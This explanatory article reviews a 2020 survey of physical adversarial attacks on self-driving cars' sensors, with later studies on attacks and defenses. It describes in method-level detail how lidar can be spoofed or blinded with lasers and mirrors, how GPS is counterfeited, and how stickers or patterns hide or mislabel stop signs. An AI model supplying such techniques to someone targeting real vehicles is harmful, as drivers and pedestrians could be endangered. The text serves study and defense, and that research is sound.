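# The 2020 survey by Pascal Frossard and colleagues of adversarial attacks on autonomous vehicles' sensors

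## What does the article cover, and what does it count as an attack?

*Toward Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) surveys ways to deceive a self-driving vehicle's sensors from outside, and defenses against them. Apostolos Modas and Pascal Frossard of the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland wrote it with Ricardo Sanchez-Matilla and Andrea Cavallaro of Queen Mary University of London. It appeared on 29 June 2020 in IEEE Signal Processing Magazine (volume 37, issue 4, pages 14 to 23). The survey focuses on adversarial perturbations, which are deliberate changes to a scene or a signal, meant to make a system decide wrongly while leaving the information in the signal largely intact.

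The survey appeared in the first half of a two-part special issue on autonomous driving. The guest editors, Karam, Katupitiya and colleagues, wrote in their introduction, *Autonomous Driving*, that they wanted tutorial-style articles on sensing and perception, and they listed platforms that can withstand adversarial attacks among the technologies the field needed. The survey fits that brief. It collects and sorts attacks that other researchers demonstrated, reviews countermeasures and proposes directions for research, but contains no new experiments.

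A footnote lists Modas and Sanchez-Matilla as equal contributors, and nothing in the text attributes a passage to any one person. The article is therefore evidence of a shared position, not of what Frossard alone thinks.

### How a vehicle perceives a scene

The survey covers five kinds of sensor. Ultrasonic sensors send out sound waves, radar sends out radio waves, and both pick up the echoes. A GPS receiver computes the vehicle's position from satellite signals. Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, supply most of the detail about the surroundings. Most of the attacks in the survey target these two.

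A camera produces a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. Software usually uses a deep neural network, a program made of layers, to turn these numbers into something a vehicle can act on, such as "stop sign ahead". Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple non-linear function. Training on labeled examples sets the weights. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli, a researcher in Frossard's laboratory, described the process in an EPFL interview, *When deep learning mistakes a coffee maker for a cobra* (2017). Roughly, the first layer analyzes edges and corners, the second basic shapes, and so on up to the whole object.

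The final layer gives every possible label a score, and the network outputs the label with the highest score. In *Robustness of classifiers*, a talk at Google in Zurich, Frossard (2017) showed a photograph of a Samoyed dog for which a network scored "Samoyed" at 16 and "papillon", another breed, at 5.7. A network that only labels an image is called a classifier. A detector also marks where each object is in the image, which a vehicle needs to know to avoid the object.

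Lidar works by timing. The sensor fires a laser pulse, waits for the reflection and computes

distance = speed of light × time / 2,

where the division by two accounts for the trip out and back. A reflection that returns after 200 billionths of a second comes from a surface 30 meters away. By steering its beams across the scene, the sensor builds up a point cloud, a set of 3D points with a measure of how much light each one reflected. Li and Ibanez-Guzman (2020), in *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*, a companion article in the same issue, explain why vehicles carry both sensors: cameras estimate distance poorly, and lidar is weak at recognizing what an object is. Lidar data also need software to find the objects in them, and increasingly that software is a neural network too. An attacker can thus go after the measurement, for example with a laser pulse timed to imitate a reflection, or after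 the network that interprets it.

### The formal definition

Modas and colleagues define an adversarial perturbation with one condition on the decision and two limits on the change:

fₘ(gᵥ(x)) ≠ fₘ(x), subject to D(gᵥ(x), x) < ε and gᵥ(x) ∈ Φ.

- x is the original signal, for instance a camera image, and m is the type of sensor it comes from.
- fₘ is the system that decides, such as a classifier or a detector.
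- v is the perturbation, and gᵥ is the function that applies it. In the simplest case gᵥ(x) = x + v, but gᵥ may also rotate or otherwise transform the signal.
- D measures the distortion between the two signals, and ε is the most that the definition allows.
- Φ is the legitimate domain of the signal. An image must remain an image, with pixel values a camera could produce.

A perturbation counts as an attack if it changes the decision while changing the signal only a little and keeping it a valid kind of signal. The condition compares the new decision with the old one, not with the correct one, so a perturbation that corrected a mistake would also meet the condition.

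Some of the attacks in the survey fit the limit on distortion poorly. The authors present this limit as part of the most common definition of adversarial attacks, and they say it implies that an attack does not destroy the information in the signal. Yet they include attacks that blind a camera with a laser, which destroys that information. In practice, they use a looser definition that includes any outside interference leading the vehicle's sensing to a wrong result.

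A toy classifier with 1,000 inputs shows why a small change can flip a decision. It multiplies each input by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds up the results. A positive total means "stop sign", a negative total means "something else", and one image scores 20.

An attacker who knows the weights lowers every input with weight +1 by 0.03 and raises every input with weight −1 by 0.03. Each change takes 0.03 off the score, so 1,000 changes take off 30. The score drops from 20 to −10, and the model no longer detects the stop sign. If the direction of each shift is random instead, most of the shifts cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.03 × √1,000, or 0.95. Random shifts of this size would have to lower the score by about 21 standard deviations to flip the same decision.

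Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n inputs and weights of average size m, a worst-case shift of ε per input moves the score by ε × m × n. The effect grows with the number of inputs even if the change to each one stays equally small, and a modest color image has over 100,000 inputs. When they tested this on a simple linear model used to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the altered digits.

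In the toy case, 30 is about 32 times 0.95, and 32 is roughly the square root of 1,000, as a general result predicts. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in a paper also called *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for linear classifiers with d inputs, random noise must typically be about √d times as large as the smallest worst-case change to flip a decision. They extended the result to non-linear classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface that separates one label from another, is nearly flat. They also studied an attacker who can only work within a randomly chosen part of the input space. With 1% of the dimensions available, the attacker needs a change about ten times the minimum, which may still be too small to notice in a complex image.

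Real networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how well the toy case applies to them. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a later review co-written by Modas and Frossard, describes networks as behaving much like linear classifiers along most random directions, but curving strongly along a few others. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, in tests of the linear explanation, networks were significantly less linear along an attack direction than along a random one. The toy case is therefore a fair guide to why random noise does so little, but it is less reliable for the direction an attacker picks.

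### Frossard's work on universal perturbations

The attacker in the toy case tailors the shifts to one classifier. Researchers usually tailored them to one image as well, starting again for the next. Frossard's group is best known for showing that tailoring to each image is often unnecessary. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), presented at a leading computer vision conference in 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a single small v that changes a network's label for most natural images. Frossard was the last of the four authors.

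Their method goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current v fails to change an image's label, the program computes the smallest addition to v that would change it, then updates v. If v exceeds a preset size limit, the program shrinks it to that limit. The program repeats its passes through the set until v changes the labels of a large enough share of the images.

The researchers built perturbations from 10,000 training images and tested them on 50,000 others, using six networks. No pixel value changed by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The label changed for 77.8% to 93.7% of the new images, depending on the network. In a separate comparison on the CaffeNet network, a universal perturbation changed 85% of labels, while random noise of equal overall size changed 10%.

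These figures count changed labels, right or wrong, as in the 2020 definition. This makes them somewhat less striking, since CaffeNet's error rate on unaltered images was already 42.6%, according to Frossard's slides. But it does not explain the gap between 85% and 10%. The paper's explanation is that the decision boundaries near quite different images tend to have similar orientations, so one perturbation can move many images across them.

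The perturbations also worked on networks other than the one they came from, though less well, changing between 39% and 74% of labels. This transferability matters for security because an attacker could prepare a perturbation on a known network and use it on an unknown one.

Frossard said in the Zurich talk that such perturbations matter because adversaries could implement them fairly easily and because they may help researchers understand the geometry of classifiers. The EPFL interview two months later names Frossard as head of the laboratory but quotes only Alhussein Fawzi and Moosavi-Dezfooli. Moosavi-Dezfooli calls the result "alarming" there.

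### Which attacks count, and how the authors sort them

Modas and colleagues describe a vehicle as a chain that runs from the environment through a sensor and a classifier to an actuator, the part that steers or brakes. The survey covers physical attacks, which change the environment or the signals that reach the sensor. It excludes on-signal attacks, which alter the data after the sensor has captured them, such as the universal perturbations that researchers added to digital images in 2017. They argue that an on-signal attacker must already have complete access to the system, which makes such attacks a matter for the vehicle's cybersecurity. This boundary is reasonable, because someone with that much access would hardly need a subtle perturbation. The survey still draws on on-signal work for the concept of universality and for the test results for adversarial training, a defense that trains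 models on altered examples.

Physical attacks use devices, objects or patches. A device attack aims equipment at the sensor, such as a laser pointer at a camera. An object attack uses a specially shaped or printed object in the scene, such as a manipulated traffic sign that looks much like an ordinary one. A patch attack needs only a sticker. The last two categories overlap. The authors later call patches a subcategory of objects, and they list two studies of stop signs under both.

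They also distinguish four goals. Hiding prevents the vehicle from detecting a real object, perhaps a pedestrian. Adding creates a false object, which may cause a sudden stop. Misclassifying changes an object's label, for example from a stop sign to a speed limit sign. Counterfeiting imitates a genuine signal to feed the sensor a false measurement. Counterfeiting describes a method more than a result, and they apply the category only to GPS. A forged lidar reflection also imitates a genuine signal, but they list it under adding.

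Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its design, its parameters and, for a trained model, the training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the system's output. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as a network's architecture but not its weights. These terms are still in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Vassilev sorted attackers into the same three levels in a presentation that year.

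Finally, the survey distinguishes perturbations by how widely they apply. A data-specific perturbation works on a single signal, such as one particular stop sign. A class-universal perturbation works on every member of a class, such as all stop signs. A data-agnostic perturbation, the kind Frossard's group had studied, works on any signal of its type. The survey applies these categories inconsistently. It cites a 2018 study by Kevin Eykholt and colleagues as an example of a data-agnostic attack on any street sign, but later classifies it as class-universal, for stop signs only.

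Modas and colleagues write that a single perturbation in the physical world could mislead "any classifier" of a given sensor type, citing the universal perturbations paper. The transfer rates in that paper, 39% to 74% on digital images, do not support so broad a claim. A few pages later, Modas and colleagues write that object and patch attacks generally transfer poorly to unknown models.

A comparison table classifies 19 entries using the whole scheme. The entries come from 16 studies, because some studies attacked more than one kind of sensor. The table also records whether researchers tested each attack physically and whether they did so in a driving setting.

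| Sensor | Entries | Means | Attacker's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic | 2 | devices | black-box |
| Radar | 1 | device | gray-box |
| GPS | 2 | devices | white-box |
| Lidar | 4 | three with devices, one with objects | two white-box, one gray-box, one both white-box and black-box |
| Camera | 10 | two with devices, eight with objects or patches | eight white-box, one gray-box, one black-box |

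Cameras account for more than half of the entries, and all eight camera attacks with objects or patches assume full knowledge of the network. Across all sensors, 13 of the 19 entries include a white-box attack. The authors call white-box and gray-box settings unrealistic because a real attacker may lack that knowledge. They do not explain how they chose the studies, so the counts may not reflect the balance of the field in 2020.

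The literature has since become too large for a table of this size. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) selected 121 papers for a survey that also covers drones and ground robots. Like the 2020 survey, they classify attacks by the attacker's knowledge, but they add other categories, including how precisely the attacker controls the resulting error and how many successive sensor readings it lasts for. They added these because an attack can succeed against one component without changing the vehicle's behavior.

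## How can a vehicle's sensors be deceived?

### Ultrasound, radar and GPS

The simplest attacks in the survey mask a sensor's signal or imitate it. With ultrasonic sensors and radar, noise at the right frequency can mask the echo from a parked car, and a false echo that arrives before the real one can make the vehicle detect an obstacle that isn't there. Modas and colleagues report that the ultrasonic attacks reach up to 10 meters when a vehicle is reversing, and that the ultrasonic and radar attacks work only against slow vehicles. An attacker can jam genuine GPS signals and replace them with stronger counterfeits, or record genuine signals and replay them late. The computed position depends on when the signals arrive, and radio waves travel about 300 meters in a microsecond, so a tiny delay causes a large error. In simulations, replayed signals shifted the computed position by hundreds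 of kilometers, but the survey lists no test of a GPS attack in a driving setting.

### False echoes in lidar

An attacker can choose where a false point appears to a lidar by controlling when an echo reaches it. Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues demonstrated this in a laboratory in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (2015). Their lidar faced a wall one meter away. When they captured the lidar's pulses and sent them back late, it registered objects at 20 and 50 meters. In a second test, they produced false copies of the wall at 40, 50 and 70 meters. The sensor's tracking software usually labeled these as large unknown objects and sometimes as cars, but it could not follow them steadily. It counted one false wall as three new objects within half a second.

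Modas and colleagues write that the relay attack also hid the object one meter away, but Petit and colleagues mention only the added echoes when they describe that test. In the second test, the sensor recorded the false walls as later echoes of the same pulses, which suggests that the real wall stayed visible.

All these false objects appeared farther away than the attacker's equipment. A relay that answers each pulse as it arrives cannot make an object appear closer than the relay itself. To fake an object 5 meters away, its answer would have to reach the sensor 33 nanoseconds after the pulse left. But the pulse takes that long just to reach a relay 10 meters away, and the answer takes as long again to return. The answer therefore arrives after at least 67 nanoseconds, and the false point appears at 10 meters or more.

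To create a nearer object, the attacker has to predict when the lidar's pulse will arrive and send the false echo before then. *Illusion and Dazzle* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2017) showed that this is possible because a typical lidar fires in a regular sequence, so an attacker who detects one pulse can predict the next ones. Random pulse timing would make this much harder. Modas and colleagues also describe a cruder attack from the same study, in which strong light at the lidar's own wavelength blinded all or part of the sensor and weaker light scattered false points at random.

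A few false points in a lidar scan are not enough to create a false car, because the detection software must first group them into an object. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tested this step on Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Using a laser indoors, they placed about 100 false points in a lidar's scan, 60 of them reliably. When they merged the false points into scans recorded on real roads, Apollo detected no false obstacle, even after they tried 100 angles and 100 random shapes. A real car at close range can return around a thousand points, far more than their laser could imitate.

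The researchers succeeded only when they used full knowledge of Apollo's network. They used a program to rotate, shift and stretch the group of false points to find a version that the network would detect as an obstacle. With 60 points, this worked in about 75% of attempts across 300 road scans. The researchers aimed to create a false obstacle 2 to 8 meters ahead, and Apollo labeled every successful one as a vehicle.

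A few false points were enough to create a false obstacle partly because Apollo converts the point cloud into a flat grid seen from above, which loses information about height. Ordinary reflections from the road can then become part of the obstacle. In one case, 20 false points produced an obstacle with 283 points.

The 75% figure therefore comes from modeling based on laser measurements. The researchers did not fire a laser at a car on the road, and they acknowledge not having shown that an attacker could aim precisely enough at a moving lidar. They also tested the laser on a 16-beam lidar, while the road scans came from a 64-beam one. When they replayed altered scans in Apollo's simulator, the software braked the car from 43 km/h to a standstill within a second. Modas and colleagues correctly list no physical test for this attack in their comparison table, but they give the 75% figure in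 their text without explaining where it came from.

### Shapes and mirrors that mislead lidar

An attacker can also change the objects that the lidar's pulses hit, instead of the pulses themselves. Printed patterns have little effect on a distance measurement, so the attacker has to rely on the object's shape. The attacker's options are limited because each point must lie where a laser beam meets a surface. In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) simulated both the lidar and Apollo's processing in a way that let a program calculate how each small change in shape would affect detection. The program then adjusted the shape step by step.

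According to Modas and colleagues, the resulting objects went undetected 71% of the time in white-box tests. In other trials, Apollo detected the object but mislabeled it, for example as a "pedestrian". The black-box version had to use trial and error, randomly changing the shape over many rounds. Modas and colleagues report that its success rates were low but give no figure.

Cao and colleagues also 3D-printed an object and tested it with a lidar mounted on a car. The Apollo software missed the object in all 36 frames. It also missed an ordinary box in 6 of 18 frames, but the object's special shape still made a clear difference.

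In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) placed a specially shaped object on a car's roof, and lidar detectors missed the whole car 80% of the time. The researchers call the object universal because one design works on many different cars.

More recently, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, deceived a lidar with ordinary flat mirrors, without using a specially shaped object or knowing the software. A mirror in front of a traffic cone deflects the lidar's pulses elsewhere, so neither the cone nor the mirror shows up as an obstacle. A board would also hide the cone, but the lidar would detect the board. In tests with a parked car, the cone vanished from the scan at all four mirror angles the researchers tried.

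Mirrors can also create false objects. Suppose a pulse travels 6 meters to a mirror and another 4 meters to a wall, then returns by the same route. The lidar calculates distance as if the pulse had traveled in a straight line, so it places a point 10 meters away in the original direction, behind the mirror. As with the relay, the false object always lies beyond the attacker's equipment.

Larger mirrors produced denser groups of points. The detector in Autoware, another open-source driving system, labeled the densest group as a car with 74% confidence. A test vehicle driving itself at 8 km/h stopped for this nonexistent car. Rear-end collisions occurred only in simulation, where a second car was following. The self-driving tests covered false objects but not the hidden cone, so there is stronger evidence that a mirror can make a vehicle stop than that it can make one hit something.

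### Blinding a camera

Bright light can overwhelm a camera. In the laboratory, Petit and colleagues partly or almost fully blinded a driver-assistance camera from distances of half a meter to two meters. Sudden bursts of light also disrupted its automatic exposure control. The disruption lasted up to 6 seconds with LEDs, but the camera never adapted to a laser beam, and Petit and colleagues recorded that blinding time as infinite. Modas and colleagues report the LED result but not the laser result. In another study the survey covers, a laser blinded a camera completely for about 3 seconds. The short range and the need for careful aim limit these attacks on a moving car.

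### Patterns that survive a change of viewpoint

Printed patterns can work from farther away, but they face a different problem. As a car approaches a sign, the sign grows in the image, its angle changes and the light may shift. A pattern computed for one photograph may fail in the next. The usual solution is a method called expectation over transformation, which optimizes a pattern for many viewing conditions at once. In the simplest version, the attacker looks for the perturbation v that minimizes

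average over t of L(fₘ(t(x + v)), y*).

- t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of size or a change of brightness.
- y* is the wrong label that the attacker wants.
- L is a loss, a number that is low when the system fₘ outputs that label with high confidence.

At each step, a program applies a new batch of random transformations to the altered image, computes which small change to v would reduce the average loss, and makes that change.

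Averaging over viewpoints favors a pattern that works fairly well from every angle over a pattern that works very well from only one. Suppose one pattern produces the wrong label with 99% confidence from one viewpoint but only 1% from nine others, while a second pattern reaches 70% from all ten. The first averages about 11% and the second 70%, so the method favors the second. Modas and colleagues report that 3D objects designed with this method reduced a classifier's accuracy from 68.8% to 1.1% across changing viewpoints and lighting.

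Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied a similar approach to stop signs. They combined simulated changes with photographs of real signs, because simulation alone can miss physical effects. They also confined the pattern to the sign and favored colors that a printer can reproduce. One version was a poster covering the whole sign, and another used black and white stickers. To test them, they filmed the signs from a car approaching from about 76 meters away at up to 32 km/h, then classified every tenth frame.

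A classifier trained on US signs classified the poster as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every frame tested, and the stickered sign as one in 84.8% of frames. The 84.8% figure counts only this intended wrong label, so the total error rate may be higher. A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, misclassified a stickered sign in 87.5% of frames.

Modas and colleagues write that the accuracy of both classifiers fell to zero in this test. The original figures from Eykholt and colleagues support that only for the first classifier with the poster. They report no poster test for the second classifier, which still classified the sign correctly from 2 of 15 positions in stationary tests with stickers.

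The researchers also cropped each image to the sign by hand, so the classifiers had an easier task than a vehicle, which must first find the sign. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that two standard detectors found these altered signs about as well as real ones.

### Hiding signs, people and whole scenes

Hiding a stop sign from a detector requires a different goal, because a detector proposes many boxes across the image and gives each a probability for every type of object. If even one box scores high enough for "stop sign", the attack fails. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) designed patterns to reduce the highest stop sign probability anywhere in the image. They also varied the sign's position during optimization, because early patterns stopped working when the sign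 moved within the image.

They designed the patterns for one detector, YOLO v2, and ran the same kind of test on another, Faster R-CNN. The recordings began about 9 meters from the sign. The table shows how often each detector missed the sign.

| Altered sign | Setting | Frames missed by YOLO v2 | Frames missed by Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Poster | outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
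| Stickers | indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Stickers | outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

Modas and colleagues give results for the poster but not the stickers. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues wrote in an earlier account of the work, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (2017), that both detectors found the sign only when the camera was about a meter away, too late for a car to react.

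The same group also made stickers that caused YOLO v2 to detect stop signs that weren't there. It detected a stop sign on a wall or cupboard in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The group calls these results preliminary.

Modas and colleagues describe several related attacks on cameras. One used expectation over transformation against Faster R-CNN and produced a chosen wrong label, such as "person", in 87% of cases and any wrong label in 93%. Another altered a fast-food logo so that a classifier read it as a traffic sign. The same researchers proposed a sign that shows one image to the camera and another to the passengers, who view it from a different angle.

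People are harder to hide from a detector than stop signs because they vary so much in appearance. Still, one adversarial patch described in the survey reduced a detector's recall, the share of people it found, to 26.4% on images where it had previously found everyone.

A patch can hide an object without touching it. Detectors use an object's surroundings as evidence, so a pattern in one part of an image can affect detections elsewhere. One such patch lowered a detector's mean average precision from 40.9% to 7.2% when researchers placed it at random positions. This measure combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, averaged over object types. The patch had less effect on distant objects. It could hide moving objects only if the patch stayed still relative to the camera, which a roadside patch would not do as a car drove past.

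### Do the patterns work on an unknown network?

Modas and colleagues conclude in their survey that object and patch attacks generally transfer poorly, which conflicts with their earlier description of transferability as "a strong property" of universal perturbations.

Part of the conflict comes from failing to distinguish between attacks that work on many inputs and attacks that work on many networks. The perturbations from Frossard's group did both to a useful degree, but they could alter every pixel of a digital image exactly as computed. A sticker covers only part of an object, and printing, changing light and the camera all alter its colors before they reach the network. The roof object designed by Tu and colleagues works across different cars, but this does not show that it would work on an unfamiliar detector.

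The stop sign results suggest that transfer depends on how much of the object the attacker can change and on the conditions. Indoors, the poster worked as well on the second detector as on the first. Outdoors, it lost almost half its effect, and the stickers lost about 70%.

Even these figures may overstate the attack's success. Eykholt and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN with a confidence threshold of 80%, much stricter than YOLO v2's, so a sign could disappear from its output after a modest loss of confidence. Their results tables also give no detection rates for an unaltered sign, so the pattern may not have caused all of the misses.

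Evtimov and colleagues expected the weaker performance on the second detector, and suggested designing patterns against several networks at once. Modas and colleagues describe one such attempt, in which a patch designed jointly for five classifiers succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about 89% for a patch designed for a single classifier. But researchers added these patches to images digitally, and the 95% is an average over the same five classifiers, so it does not measure how well the patch would work on others.

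The survey's later, more cautious statement therefore fits the physical evidence better, although the indoor poster result is a clear exception. Poor transfer also matters less for attacks that corrupt the measurement itself. Yahia and colleagues' mirrors needed no pattern tailored to a network because they changed the point cloud before any network processed it.

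## Which defenses does the article review, and how well do they work?

### Checking whether a signal is genuine

Most of the survey's defenses for ultrasonic sensors, GPS and lidar test whether a signal is genuine before the vehicle acts on it. An ordinary ultrasonic sensor always sends the same ping and accepts the first echo that returns, so an attacker can fool it with a forged echo that arrives before the real one. Modas and colleagues describe a sensor that customizes its pings and compares each echo with the ping it sent. An attacker who doesn't know the current ping produces a poor match. A group of sensors, with one transmitting and several listening, can also detect and locate an attacker. Modas and colleagues suggest adapting both ideas to radar.

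A GPS receiver can predict its next readings from earlier, trusted ones. If the new position, time or frequency shift differs too much from the prediction, the receiver treats it as an attack and discards its computed position. An attacker who changes the position very slowly might stay under the threshold. A strong counterfeit drowns out the real signal without erasing it, so the receiver can also subtract the signal it is tracking and search what remains for a second signal from the same satellite. A receiver with two antennas can also compare how signals reach each one, since real satellites are spread across the sky while a single counterfeiter transmits from one place.

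For lidar, the survey suggests using several sensors with different wavelengths, so that an attacker needs a matching laser for each. A lidar can also skip pulses unpredictably and treat any echo it receives for a skipped pulse as a sign of attack. Shortening the time it listens after each pulse gives an attacker less time to insert false echoes but reduces the sensor's range. For example, cutting the listening time from one microsecond to half a microsecond reduces the range from 150 meters to 75.

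The survey also suggests randomizing the pulses, which hinders attackers who have to predict them to create a nearby object. A one-nanosecond prediction error moves the false point by 15 centimeters. If the lidar shifts each pulse randomly by up to 100 nanoseconds, a false point can land 15 meters from its target. The shift changes from pulse to pulse, so the points scatter instead of forming the back of a car.

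Random timing doesn't stop a relay, which waits for each pulse before answering, or a mirror, which returns the lidar's own pulses.

### How newer lidars performed

The survey gives no success rates for these checks. Around 2019, manufacturers began selling lidars with random timing or with pulse fingerprinting, which marks each pulse so that the sensor can recognize its own echo. They added these features mainly to stop neighboring lidars from interfering with each other. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, presented at a security conference in 2024, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested how well the features resist attacks. They studied nine lidars, three older and six newer. Earlier research had relied heavily on one older model, the 16-beam VLP-16.

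Their improved laser placed more than 6,000 false points in the VLP-16's scan, in shapes they chose. That is enough to form the shape of a whole car. Cao and colleagues could place only about 100, so they had to exploit a weakness in Apollo's network. One of the survey's software defenses, filtering out reflections from the ground, targets that weakness, so it is less effective against the improved laser.

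However, the VLP-16 was the only one of seven lidars in this test that let the attacker choose the shape. An older model with 32 beams fired two at once, so false points appeared in pairs at the same distance. The five newer lidars all had random timing or fingerprinting, and the attacker could not synchronize with them. Earlier studies had assumed that attackers could place a chosen pattern, but they had tested only the VLP-16.

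Firing laser pulses at random still added false points to the newer sensors' scans, from 28 on one model to 19,182 on another. The researchers attribute the low count of 28 to not having a laser that matched that sensor's wavelength. This result supports the survey's advice to use several wavelengths, but only against an attacker who lacks the right equipment.

Sato and colleagues then simulated whether detectors would mistake the scattered points for a car. Five detectors trained on the same road data detected the false car in 80% to 100% of cases without random timing, but their average rates fell to between 16% and 34% with it. The training data made a large difference. One detector design still detected the false car every time when trained on a dataset called nuScenes, while the rate for the version in Apollo fell from 88% to 10%.

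These simulations may overstate the protection. By the study's formula, one lidar's random timing variation of about 5 nanoseconds should move points by about 0.75 meters, but the simulation used 1.5 meters. The other timing figures also appear to be twice what the formula gives.

Random timing worked less well against attacks that hide objects. The researchers fired a million pulses per second, often enough for one to arrive during nearly every measurement, whatever the lidar's timing. Each pulse moved a real point to a random distance or out of range. In an outdoor test, Apollo's detector missed five real cars for more than 10 seconds. In simulated driving at 40 km/h, a vehicle whose lidar used random timing hit the car ahead in all ten runs when the attack began at least 17 meters away. Sato and colleagues rate random timing as highly effective against such attacks because it lowered the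 attacks' success rate against detectors, but that rating is hard to reconcile with the collisions.

Fingerprinting worked better against the attack that removes points. One lidar sends pulses in pairs and seems to check the gap between them. The attack removed only 113 of its points and caused no collisions in simulation, although researchers overcame this defense in 2025. Fingerprinting of this strength reduced the success rate of attacks that insert false cars by only about 3%, because many detectors can recognize a car from 100 points. More complex fingerprints need more pulses, and eye safety limits their total power. Splitting the same power among four pulses would roughly halve the sensor's range.

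### Training on altered examples

Checking signals doesn't help a camera with a sticker on a stop sign, because the sticker is really there and the light from it is genuine. The defense has to change the network. The survey favors adversarial training, which Modas and colleagues write as

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [max over v in S of L(gᵥ(x), y, θ)].

- θ stands for the network's weights, and y is the correct label for the signal x.
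- S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use.
- L is a loss that is high when the network gets the label wrong.

The inner maximum represents the attacker. For each training image, a program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss, then adjusts every pixel's value slightly in the direction that increases the loss. If the total change exceeds the limit, the program reduces it to fit. The program repeats these steps several times, often seven, to approximate the worst perturbation in S.

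In the outer part, which is the defensive step, the program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, then moves to the next batch. It has to search for new perturbations each time because the old ones may no longer fool the updated network.

The toy classifier with 1,000 inputs illustrates the effect of this training. Its score for the stop sign was 20, and shifts of 0.03 per input lowered it by 30. Suppose that 100 of the inputs contribute 12 of the 20 points. A classifier that uses only those inputs scores 12 on the unaltered image, and the worst attack lowers that only to 9. It resists the attack because it ignores many weak clues, but those clues helped to classify unaltered images, which is one reason robustness can reduce accuracy.

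The search also makes training slow. With seven steps per image, the program does roughly eight times as much work as in ordinary training, and *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* reports up to fifty times as much. The survey describes a faster method that updates the perturbation and the weights in the same pass. The survey's figures for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, come from this method. Its other figures are for MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains tiny color pictures in ten categories.

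Researchers commonly use RobustBench for newer results. This public leaderboard tests networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table compares the survey's figures with leading RobustBench results.

| Images | Adversarial accuracy, 2020 survey | Clean accuracy, 2020 survey | Adversarial accuracy, leaderboard | Clean accuracy, leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 90% | about 98% | not included | not included |
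| CIFAR-10 | about 52% | about 80% | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| ImageNet | about 44% | about 65% | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The comparison is rough because the survey doesn't give the size of its perturbations. On the leaderboard, an attacker can change each color value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10, and by up to 4 for ImageNet. Even so, the improvement is large. It also took a lot of data, including 300 million extra synthetic images to train the CIFAR-10 leader.

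The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which reported that the newest network on the leaderboard dated from 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported a higher result. With a very large network and dataset, it beat an ImageNet record of just under 60% by 11.4 percentage points, which implies an adversarial accuracy of about 71%.

Making networks robust still reduces their accuracy, as Frossard and colleagues warned. Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. The ImageNet network in the table was 12.2 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary network. Some of that gap comes from differences in design, but robust ImageNet networks were still an average of 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design.

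### Defenses that only look strong

Modas and colleagues warn that many defenses only obscure the model, a problem called gradient masking. Most white-box attacks follow the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the loss. If a defense makes the gradient useless, for example by rounding the pixel values, the attack fails even though harmful perturbations still exist. An attacker can find them by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation, or by trying changes to the input and observing the output. They therefore recommend testing defenses with strong attacks, including some that don't use gradients.

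*Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when more than 50 defended models were retested with AutoAttack, their robustness was often more than 10 percentage points lower than earlier tests had indicated. It also reports that a popular variant of adversarial training can mask gradients under some settings.

In a recent example from the leaderboard, a network called MeanSparse reached 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and Bunzel calls it the most robust. But RobustBench also lists its accuracy as 73.10% under an attack that works around its added filtering step, which puts it behind the leader at 73.71%. The ImageNet network in the table uses the same technique, so its 62.12% may be slightly too high as well. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different network first on ImageNet.

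### Curvature and detectors

Frossard's group studied what adversarial training does to a network and looked for a cheaper way to get the same effect. They found that it makes decision boundaries less curved. For a small change of size r in one direction, the loss rises by about

slope × r + ½ × curvature × r².

If the slope is 1 and the image changes by 0.5, the loss rises by 0.5 with no curvature and by 5.5 with a curvature of 40. A network can therefore have a gentle slope at the original image and still fail on a slightly changed one.

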